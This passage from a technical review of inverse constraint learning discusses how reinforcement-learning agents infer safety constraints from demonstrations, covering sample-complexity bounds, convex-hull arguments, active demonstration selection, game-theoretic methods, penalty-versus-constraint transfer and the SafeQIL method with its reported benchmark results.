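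A one-step choice between a motorway, a main road and a coast road shows what goes wrong. Suppose a driver may take the motorway on at most half of all trips. Two optimal drivers who reach this limit take the roads with probabilities (½, ½, 0) and (½, 0, ½). The lemma requires three drivers, but the policies at the limit form a line segment, and any third driver would be a mixture of these two. The difference between the two drivers is (0, ½, −½), which is perpendicular to every cost vector of the form (*a*, *b*, *b*). If *a* is greater than *b*, the vector gives the right rule. If they are equal, every road costs the same and the vector cannot separate safe from unsafe policies. If *a* is smaller, the rule is reversed, and the driver must use the motorway on at least half of all trips.

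The learner can improve on the lemma by requiring each demonstrator's cost to be exactly 0, not just equal to the others'. In the example, this leaves only multiples of (1, −1, −1), and a single policy known to be unsafe fixes the sign. With more states, a family of at least |S| dimensions remains. In the earlier grid with 36 cells and four actions, that minimum is 36 dimensions out of 144, and reaching it takes 108 independent demonstrators rather than 144. With enough independent demonstrators, the remaining costs differ only by rescaling and by changes that leave every comparison between policies intact. The learner therefore still recovers the right safe set for the dynamics it observed, but the recovered cost may be wrong for other dynamics.

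It is also a mistake to require demonstrators who care only about reward to be in the interior. Such a demonstrator can be optimal both in the interior and at the limit only if its reward is a multiple of the safety cost, apart from changes that don't affect comparisons, so all the tasks would be essentially the same. Demonstrators at the edges, who never take certain actions, can determine the surface just as well.

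The condition is even less suitable for suboptimal demonstrators. Suppose the first driver, out of habit, takes the motorway on only 40 per cent of trips and the main road on the rest. A learner that assumes both drivers are at the limit will conclude that the permitted share of motorway trips rises with the share of coast-road trips, although the true rule doesn't involve the coast road.

### A guarantee for the average task

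A learner doesn't need the exact constraint if it only has to behave well on tasks like those it has seen. Kim and colleagues' second condition assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With *m* candidate constraints, enough tasks let the learner estimate how well every candidate separates its own policies from the demonstrators'. If costs are between 0 and 1 per step, their proof gives

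K ≥ 2 ln(2m/p) / ε²

as a sufficient number of tasks for an error of at most ε per step, except with probability *p*. For 1,000 candidates, *p* = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,100 tasks. With only ten tasks, the bound allows an error of 1.46 per step, more than the highest possible cost, so it does not explain the success in the maze.

The resulting theorem compares the learner with the demonstrators, who need not be optimal. On average over tasks, the learner's reward is at most 2ε per step lower than theirs. Its true safety cost exceeds theirs by at most 3ε per step, plus an error from training that shrinks with more rounds. With ε = 0.1, the 3ε term alone allows a large excess of 0.3 per step. An average can also hide a dangerous task, since an excess of 0.05 per step could mean that the learner breaks the rule at every step of one task in 20.

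The proof has a gap that matters when demonstrators are too cautious. It assumes that a policy that meets a candidate constraint has no higher cost under that candidate than the demonstrators do. But the policy may use the whole allowance while the demonstrators stay well below it. Suppose the demonstrators are 5 units below the limit of a false candidate and exactly at the limit of the true rule. The learner trains under the false candidate, uses up those 5 units and exceeds the true limit by 3. The method selects the candidate under which the learner's cost most exceeds the demonstrators' cost. The difference is 5 under the false candidate and 3 under the true rule, so the learner keeps the false candidate and stays unsafe.

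The gap disappears for hard constraints, such as the maze walls. If no cost is negative and the threshold is 0, the demonstrators and any policy that satisfies the candidate constraint all have a cost of exactly 0, leaving no unused allowance.

### How quickly the convex hull reaches the best policy

Lindner and colleagues don't know the rewards, so varied tasks help them mainly by enlarging the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations. In their convergence theorems, they derive how many demonstrations are enough for the hull to probably contain the best safe policy for a new task. They assume that every reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the new task comes from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones.

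An optimal demonstrator will usually be at a corner of the true safe set. The learner does worse than the best safe policy only if no demonstrator has shown it the corner that suits the new task. If the safe set has *N* corners, the probability of this is at most *p* after

k ≥ ln(p/N) / ln(1 − p/N)

demonstrations. Three features with separate lower and upper limits form a box with 8 corners. For *p* = 0.05, the formula then gives about 810 demonstrations.

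This is more cautious than necessary. Suppose a share *q* of tasks needs a particular corner. That corner causes a loss only if the new task needs it and none of the *k* earlier tasks did, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ. This probability is small for common corners, because the learner has almost certainly seen them, and for rare ones, because the learner seldom needs them. It never exceeds about 0.37/(*k* + 1), so with 8 corners, 59 demonstrations are enough for any distribution of tasks, and 23 are enough if the corners are equally common. The number of corners is the greater worry, since it can grow like *n* to the power *d*/2 with *n* constraints and *d* features.

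Optimal demonstrators can also show that some policies are unsafe, even if the learner doesn't know their rewards. The three drivers, for example, have feature expectations (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the second driver is optimal for some weighted sum of the features and is not indifferent between the three points, then (3, 1) must be unsafe. The step from (2, 1) to (3, 1) combines two moves, one directly away from (0, 0) and one directly away from (1, 2), each a third as long as the distance from that point to (2, 1). The driver likes (2, 1) at least as much as either of the other points, so neither move lowers the reward, and at least one raises it. If (3, 1) were safe, the driver would have chosen it. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner can be certain a point is unsafe only if it lies beyond a demonstrator in this way. The argument requires the driver to be exactly optimal, because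 a slightly careless driver might have overlooked (3, 1).

### Why the Boltzmann bound is so large

For Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the denominator in the second convergence theorem becomes ln(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ))). With β = 1, three features and γ = 0.9, the exponential is exp(−30), and the required number of demonstrations rises to about 54 trillion.

The bound gets worse as β grows, although a higher β means better demonstrators. The proof uses one lower limit for the probability of every safe policy, so the limit has to hold even for the policy a demonstrator likes least, which becomes exponentially less likely as β rises. But the learner needs to see the policies that are best for some task, and these become more likely.

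For comparison, suppose a demonstrator chooses among only eight policies, one for each corner, and the best one for the task is worth 1 more than each of the others. The last column shows how many demonstrations of that task are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the best policy at least once.

| β | Bound from the theorem | Needed in the eight-policy example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23 |
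| 1 | 54 trillion | 10 |
| 5 | about 7 × 10⁶⁵ | 1 |

The first row points to an error in the proof. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, yet the theorem requires no demonstrations. The proof treats a probability density as a probability. If the policies form a continuum, a demonstrator with finite β has zero probability of choosing a corner exactly. The hull can then come arbitrarily close to the best policy but generally never contains it. If there are only *M* policies, dividing the lower limit by *M* repairs the theorem and makes the bound about *M* times as large.

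### Demonstrators scattered inside the safe set

Some demonstrators may be so inefficient that their behaviour is spread roughly at random through the safe set. Mathematicians call the convex hull of random points a random polytope and measure how much of the surrounding set it misses. With one feature, the hull of *n* uniformly random points is the interval between the lowest and the highest, which on average misses 2/(*n* + 1) of the safe range, or 2 per cent with 99 drivers.

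More features make this much slower. According to *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (2015), the expected missing share in *d* dimensions is between order (ln *n*)^(*d* − 1)/*n* and order *n*^(−2/(*d* + 1)), depending on the shape of the set. *A universal deviation inequality for random polytopes* (2013) reports that the missing volume is largest for ellipsoids and smallest for simple polytopes, in which as few faces as possible meet at each corner. A finite number of linear constraints produces a polytope, so the faster rate, (ln *n*)^(*d* − 1)/*n*, applies here.

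Even this rate depends heavily on the number of features. Without constant factors, the expression for three features is 0.048 at 1,000 demonstrators and 0.0085 at 10,000. For five features, it is still 0.72 at 10,000. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) prove in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* that a number of points exponential in the dimension is enough to nearly fill a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

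These figures overstate how well the learner does, because the corners, where the best policies are, fill last. Suppose three features can each safely range from 0 to 1, and the reward is their sum. The learner needs about 5,300 random demonstrators to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one comes within 5 per cent of the maximum reward. With ten features, it needs about 11 billion. Using the hull doesn't reduce these numbers, because a linear reward always reaches its maximum over the hull at one of the demonstrators.

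Demonstrators who press against at least one limit can do better, even if they are random in every other respect. For *n* random points on the surface of a cube in *d* dimensions, *The convex hull of random points on the boundary* (2019) shows that the missing volume is at least of order *n*^(−*d*/(*d* − 1)). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.00003 for 1,000 points in three dimensions. A learner can gain more from demonstrations near the limits than from many elsewhere, so it helps if the learner can ask for them.

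### Choosing where a demonstration starts and ends

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, let the learner choose the start and goal of each new demonstration, while the demonstrator decides how to get from one to the other. Their method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint's value at every point and how uncertain each estimate is.

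1. Use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to find the states where the demonstrators were at the limit, and the direction in which the forbidden region lies.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these states, and draw several possible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each possible constraint, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that an efficient path between them should press against the boundary near that point. The learner doesn't know whether the boundary bulges outwards or inwards there, so it picks one pair for each case.
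5. Collect the new demonstrations and repeat.

The comparison method picked start and goal points at random. In tests on a simulated vehicle with a steering model and three obstacle shapes, the chosen demonstrations led to correct labels for 99.96, 100 and 99.56 per cent of 2,500 test points, compared with 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 per cent for the random ones. For the third shape, that is 11 errors compared with 127. On a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.19 per cent with the chosen demonstrations and 94.23 per cent with the random ones. Most test points are far from any boundary and easy to classify, so the difference in accuracy near the boundary is larger than the difference between these overall percentages.

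Choosing tasks in this way removes the ambiguity about places that no demonstrator had a reason to approach. In the five-by-five grid, no trip between other cells could show which of two cells was forbidden. Asking for a trip to each of them would show this, provided the demonstrator can refuse. Qiu and colleagues ask only for start and goal points that are likely enough to be safe under their model, but their threshold was a probability of 0.55 for most of these points and 0.3 for some, so human demonstrators would need to be able to refuse.

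A good choice of task can also make up for some suboptimality. In the earlier waypoint example, a detour around (1, 0) lengthened a stretch of the path from 2 units to 2.83. If that stretch is part of a 20-unit trip, δ must be below about 0.04 for the detour to show that (1, 0) is forbidden. If the learner requests the stretch as a separate trip, any δ below 0.41 is enough. Qiu and colleagues' method already places the start and goal as close to the uncertain point as it safely can, so it would tend to have this advantage.

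But their method assumes that every demonstration is locally optimal, as the demonstrations in their simulations were. If a driver always swings a metre too wide, they will do so around every obstacle the learner queries. The learner would then place the whole boundary a metre too far out and become more confident in it with each demonstration.

Other planned demonstrations can help separate preferences from rules. For each task, *DEMONSTRATE* collects one set of demonstrations in which the unsafe region does not affect the best path and another in which it does. The learner infers the task cost from the first set, then uses it to infer the constraint from the second. If a driver takes the coast road even where no rule could affect the route, the learner can identify the preference from the first set and won't mistake it for a prohibition. However, whoever collects the demonstrations has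 to know where the unsafe region affects the best path, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

### Trajectories marked as unsafe

A recording that someone has marked as a violation is direct evidence of what is forbidden. In the shortcut example, one such recording of another driver taking the shortcut shows that at least one place on it is forbidden. This is the same condition that a forgone gain provides, Σ O(*z*) ≥ 1 over the cells on the trajectory, but it holds for any δ or β. The learner doesn't need to know the reward or why the first driver took the long route, even if the reason was habit or ignorance.

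In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) use a small set of these "non-preferred" trajectories, which earn high reward but break the rules by a large margin. They point out that such data often already exist, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. The learner also has a much larger set of high-reward trajectories, some safe and some not, with no reward or cost labels.

A neural network gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total cost of a non-preferred trajectory above that of a trajectory from the large set. This comparison is sometimes wrong because the large set also contains violations, but it is right on average. A second objective trains the network to represent steps from the same short stretch of a trajectory similarly. The policy then imitates the large set while avoiding actions that lead to high predicted costs.

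On six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards to avoid, OSIL was about as safe as a method that was given the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that it beat the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. When they reduced the number of non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 5 in one navigation task, safety gradually got worse, because a smaller set covers fewer kinds of violation.

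OSIL does not need the demonstrators to be safe, but it does need them to perform well. It imitates the large set to earn reward, so it would also copy a driver's missed turns and detours. The labels don't mark which step broke the rule, so if every non-preferred trajectory passes through the same harmless junction and few of the others do, the network may assign a high cost to that junction.

The learner also can't learn much from flagrant violations about exactly where a limit lies. Suppose the cautious driver always keeps a three-second gap, and someone labels a recording with a one-second gap as unsafe. If the gap was the reason for the label, the rule must require more than one second and at most three. To find out whether it requires two, the learner needs a violation or a safe demonstration closer to the limit.

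## Acting safely without knowing the exact constraint

A learner that keeps the cautious driver's three-second gap doesn't need to know whether the rule requires two seconds or three, because it is safe either way. Copying everything else the driver does would be just as safe, but would also reproduce the missed turns and detours. A better policy would be at least as safe as the driver's under every rule that might be the true one, and otherwise as efficient as possible.

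### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues look for such a policy by treating a single task as a game. One player chooses the learner's policy, and the other chooses a constraint that makes this policy look less safe than the demonstrator's. The learner knows the task reward and has a class of candidate cost functions. Let J(π, c) be the expected total cost of policy π under candidate *c*, and let πᴰ be the demonstrator's policy. The excess cost of π is

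Δ(π, c) = J(π, c) − J(πᴰ, c).

If this is positive, π is less safe than the demonstrator according to *c*. The game has four steps.

1. Start with any candidate.
2. Train the policy that earns the most reward while costing no more than the demonstrator does under the current candidate.
3. For each candidate, add up the excess costs of all the policies trained so far. Choose the candidate with the largest total, minus a regularisation term that keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.
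4. Return to step 2 with the new candidate.

Suppose a driver takes the usual 12-minute road on half of all trips and the 15-minute road on the other half, but never the 10-minute shortcut. The learner thinks there may be a limit on how often drivers can use the shortcut, or on how often they can use the slow road. It starts by limiting only the slow road, so its first policy takes the shortcut on every trip. The driver never takes the shortcut, so the constraint player switches to a limit on the shortcut, set at zero to match the driver's use. The next policy takes the usual road on every trip, which satisfies both possible limits, and the game settles there. The learner now averages 12 minutes to the driver's 13.5, but still doesn't know whether the shortcut is forbidden.

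The result depends on which rules the learner considers possible.

| Candidate rules | Best policy that is as safe as the driver under all of them | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| a limit on the slow road only | shortcut every time | 10 |
| a limit on the shortcut or the slow road | usual road every time | 12 |
| a limit on any of the three roads | usual road and slow road, half the time each | 13.5 |

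In the first row, the learner is unsafe if the true rule forbids the shortcut, because that rule isn't among its candidates. In the last row, it considers so many rules that it has to copy the driver exactly. The same happens whenever every possible cost function is a candidate. The learner can't visit any state-action pair more often than the demonstrator does. On trips of a fixed length, it can't visit any pair less often either, because it would have to visit another pair more often. It therefore imitates the demonstrator, including the inefficiency, as a learner restricted to the convex hull of one demonstrator would.

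### Why the learner is nearly as safe as the demonstrator

The reward half of the guarantee follows from step 2. The demonstrator's policy meets the limit, since the limit is the demonstrator's cost. The best policy within the limit therefore gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator.

The safety half uses a standard idea from game theory called regret. After *N* rounds, the constraint player's regret is how much larger the total excess would have been if it had chosen the best single candidate in every round. For suitable algorithms, the average regret per round, written ε here, shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. For every candidate *c* in the class, this means

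(1/N) Σ Δ(πᵢ, c) ≤ (1/N) Σ Δ(πᵢ, cᵢ) + ε,

where *c*ᵢ is the candidate in round *i* and πᵢ is the policy trained under it. Step 2 ensures that Δ(πᵢ, *c*ᵢ) is never positive, so the first term on the right is at most zero. Therefore

(1/N) Σ Δ(πᵢ, c) ≤ ε for every candidate c.

If the true cost function is in the class, the inequality holds for it too. An average of at most ε means that at least one of the policies exceeds the demonstrator's true cost by no more than ε. (One line of the published proof has this difference the wrong way round, but the theorem is right.)

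The theorem doesn't identify that policy, and the learner can't find it by measuring the true cost, which it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues choose among the policies with validation data. The learner can instead pick one of the *N* policies at random before each trip. Because expected cost is linear, this mixture's excess is the average in the inequality, so it is at most ε under every candidate at once. But the mixture includes the early mistakes. In the three-road example, a mixture of ten rounds would take the shortcut on one trip in ten.

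Kim and colleagues' proof doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal, and it doesn't need a bound δ or a rationality parameter β. The learner doesn't infer why the driver avoided the shortcut, so the driver's habit or ignorance can't lead it to an unsafe conclusion. The learner may still lose time by avoiding a shortcut that was safe all along.

### The demonstrator's standard of safety

The proof doesn't assume that the demonstrator is safe either. It shows only that the learner is about as safe as the demonstrator. If the true limit on discounted tailgating is 3 and the driver averages 4, the learner may also average 4. If the driver averages 1, the learner has to stay near 1 even after it has found the right cost function, because it has no evidence that the limit is 3.

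The guarantee also covers only average cost, so a single trip can still have a cost far above the demonstrator's average. If the demonstrator never breaks a hard constraint and each violation has a cost of 1, the excess ε is the allowed violation rate, so an ε of 0.01 allows an average of one violation per hundred trips.

Kim and colleagues ignore the error from estimating the demonstrator's cost from a limited number of recordings. They use 20 in their experiments. A demonstrator who breaks the rule on 14 per cent of trips would still produce 20 recordings with no violations about one time in twenty.

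The guarantee also does not cover safety during training. The first policy in the three-road example takes the shortcut because no candidate rules it out yet. Where violations do real harm, the learner should run these rounds in a simulator.

### Noisy demonstrators

In the previous section's experiment with noisy demonstrators, the learner missed the exact speed limit and the exact line that the robot could not cross, but its policies were as safe as the demonstrators' and earned more reward. This is probably because the candidate constraints measured only speed or position. The learner had to match the demonstrators' safety on those measures, but it could move the robot's legs without the wasteful jitter.

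A habit that affects the quantity the constraints measure would be harder to correct. If a driver always drives at 40 where the limit is 50, and every candidate constraint concerns speed, the learner will drive at about 40 too. It can still take a more direct route, as long as it spends no more time at high speed than the driver did.

In the experiments with clean demonstrations, the excess shrank over the rounds. In the speed task, the learner's total cost over a run of 1,000 steps or more exceeded the demonstrators' by 244 after one round and by 22 after ten. In the line task, it ended 134 below theirs. Kim and colleagues also tried estimating the constraint once instead of repeatedly, using an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method. The resulting policies exceeded the demonstrators' cost by 135 in the speed task and 1,958 in the line task. This is weak evidence against the original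 method, because the adaptation replaced both its trajectory sampling and its integer program.

### Turning a constraint into a penalty

Step 2 of the game requires an algorithm that maximises reward under a limit on cost. A common approach is to maximise *r* − λ*c*, the reward minus a penalty proportional to the cost. The algorithm raises the weight λ when the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. One possible simplification is to drop the constraint and learn the penalty λ*c* directly by inverse reinforcement learning.

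Lindner and colleagues prove two results against this. First, a penalty may permit unsafe behaviour even on the original task. In the opening section's example, where the best safe policy goes fast half the time, only a penalty of exactly 1 makes that policy optimal, but the same penalty also makes always going fast optimal. The constrained algorithm avoids this problem because its weight moves back and forth around 1, so it alternates between always going fast and never going fast, and returns a mixture of the two policies.

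The second result is that one penalty may not work for two tasks. Suppose a driver chooses between two manoeuvres on each trip and may use each on at most half of all trips. The only safe policy is to use both equally often. In one task the manoeuvres have the same reward, so a penalty that makes the safe policy optimal must be the same for both. In another task the second manoeuvre has a reward 1 higher, so its penalty must be 1 larger. No single penalty meets both conditions.

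Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the learned constraint differently for each task. In the example, a cost of 1 on the second manoeuvre works if its weight is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. But if a third task makes the first manoeuvre worth 1 more, the penalty has to fall on that manoeuvre, and no positive weight can move it there. The example has two limits, so the learner needs two cost functions with separate weights. Rescaling fully resolves the objection only when there is a single true cost function.

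Lindner and colleagues also tested learned penalties in their gridworld and driving simulations. One version averaged the rewards inferred from the different demonstrators, another learned a shared penalty alongside their separate rewards, and a third was given the demonstrators' true rewards. None was safe in the gridworld. In the driving simulation, the penalty-based learners usually avoided crashes, which would also have reduced their reward. They ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward, and they broke the constraints much more often when the reward changed.

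### When the two approaches are equivalent

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that learning a separate constraint is often an unnecessary complication. In the single-task game, the multiplier λ and the constraint function *c* affect the policy only through their product. If the class of candidate constraint functions contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its members, the learner can search for the product directly. This removes one of three nested optimisations without changing the value of the game.

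Kim and colleagues' regret bound fails under this equivalence because they prove it for a class of bounded costs, and a class that contains all multiples is unbounded. With such a class, the constraint player could make any positive excess arbitrarily large. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the bound often doesn't apply to large neural networks anyway.

Hugessen and colleagues compared penalty learning with the neural maximum-likelihood method on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark. The full version of penalty learning discouraged penalties on demonstrated states, estimated future reward and future penalties separately, and periodically reset part of the network. It earned significantly more reward before the first violation and, on most measures, broke the constraint significantly less often. However, the two methods trained their policies with different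 algorithms, and the researchers do not conclude that penalties are better in all cases.

In a further test on HalfCheetah, the share of demonstrations that broke the rule was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Both methods kept violations near zero in all three cases, so a learner can be safer than its demonstrators, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The result may be fragile, since the maximum-likelihood method did much worse at 80 per cent in the original benchmark.

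In 2025, Yue and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about penalties because they tested what happens when the task changes. A penalty large enough for the original task became too small for the new one. In one small grid, a penalty of 3 explained why the demonstrator went round a forbidden cell when the goal was worth 10. When the goal's value doubled and some moves became unreliable, the learner entered the cell despite the penalty.

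The same pattern held in four larger grids. The goal was worth 1 during the demonstrations and between 2 and 15 afterwards, and random moves became twice as common. Penalties took fewer rounds to learn than cost functions, but they led to unsafe policies in the new environments. With the learned cost functions, the safety cost fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

These findings are compatible because the two groups use the learned numbers differently on a new task. Yue and colleagues add the old penalty to the new reward without changing its size. Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as a constraint again and finding a new weight for it. In the small grid, a learner could treat the penalty of 3 as a safety cost of 3 and set the limit to zero. The forbidden cell would then stay off limits however large the reward for reaching the goal.

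This works for a hard constraint because its limit is always zero. A limit on expected cost is harder to carry over. In the single-task game, the demonstrator's cost serves as the limit, but nobody has demonstrated the new task. In their multi-task method, Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrators' average true cost is at most zero and use zero as the limit. Yue and colleagues note that if the constraint limits only expected cost, a learned cost function no longer guarantees safety after a transfer, though it still handles changes in reward better than a penalty does.

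### SafeQIL: distrusting unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, a 2026 method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, estimates how familiar each state is and uses this estimate in place of a safety cost, without inferring a constraint or a fixed penalty. It is meant for cases where a learner could err either by avoiding everything the demonstrators didn't do or by pursuing high rewards through states it has no information about.

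A neural network learns to distinguish demonstrated states from those the learner visits, and gives each state a probability *p* of being a demonstrated one. The learner then values a step at roughly

p · r + (1 − p) · ln p,

where *r* is the task reward. For a reward of 1, a step is worth about 0.89 at *p* = 0.9, 0.15 at *p* = 0.5 and −1.97 at *p* = 0.1. The learner adds up these values over future steps, so it prefers actions that lead back to familiar states if it has strayed. SafeQIL also discourages it from valuing any action in an unfamiliar state more highly than what the demonstrator did in the most similar demonstrated state.

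In the shortcut example, SafeQIL would tend to keep the learner on the demonstrated road, because the shortcut is unfamiliar whether a rule forbids it or the driver has never heard of it. It can still improve on a suboptimal demonstrator by choosing better actions in familiar states, such as driving on where the demonstrator stopped for no reason.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people steering simulated vehicles with a keyboard, and gave each method 40 of these demonstrations per task. The table shows average reward, then average safety cost. The approximate posterior is the method from the 2022 benchmark, and the unconstrained learner maximises reward alone.

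| Task | SafeQIL | Approximate posterior | Unconstrained learner | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press the right button | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object to a goal | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

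SafeQIL's safety cost was 30 to 93 per cent lower than the unconstrained learner's. The approximate posterior was safer on the circle and button tasks, but it did very badly at pressing buttons and pushing objects. SafeQIL lost less reward on the button and pushing tasks, though its rewards there were negative.

The human demonstrators had no safety cost on any of the four tasks and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three, so copying them perfectly would have been safer on all four and more rewarding on those three. SafeQIL also has no guarantee like the one for the single-task game. Its main theorem assumes that the learner classifies each state as either safe or unsafe, but the algorithm uses a probability instead, and Papadopoulos and Vouros say the result may then fail.

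They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost on the first task was 29 instead of 34, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 14 instead of 3. On this task, the limit made the learner's behaviour more consistent without making it safer on average.
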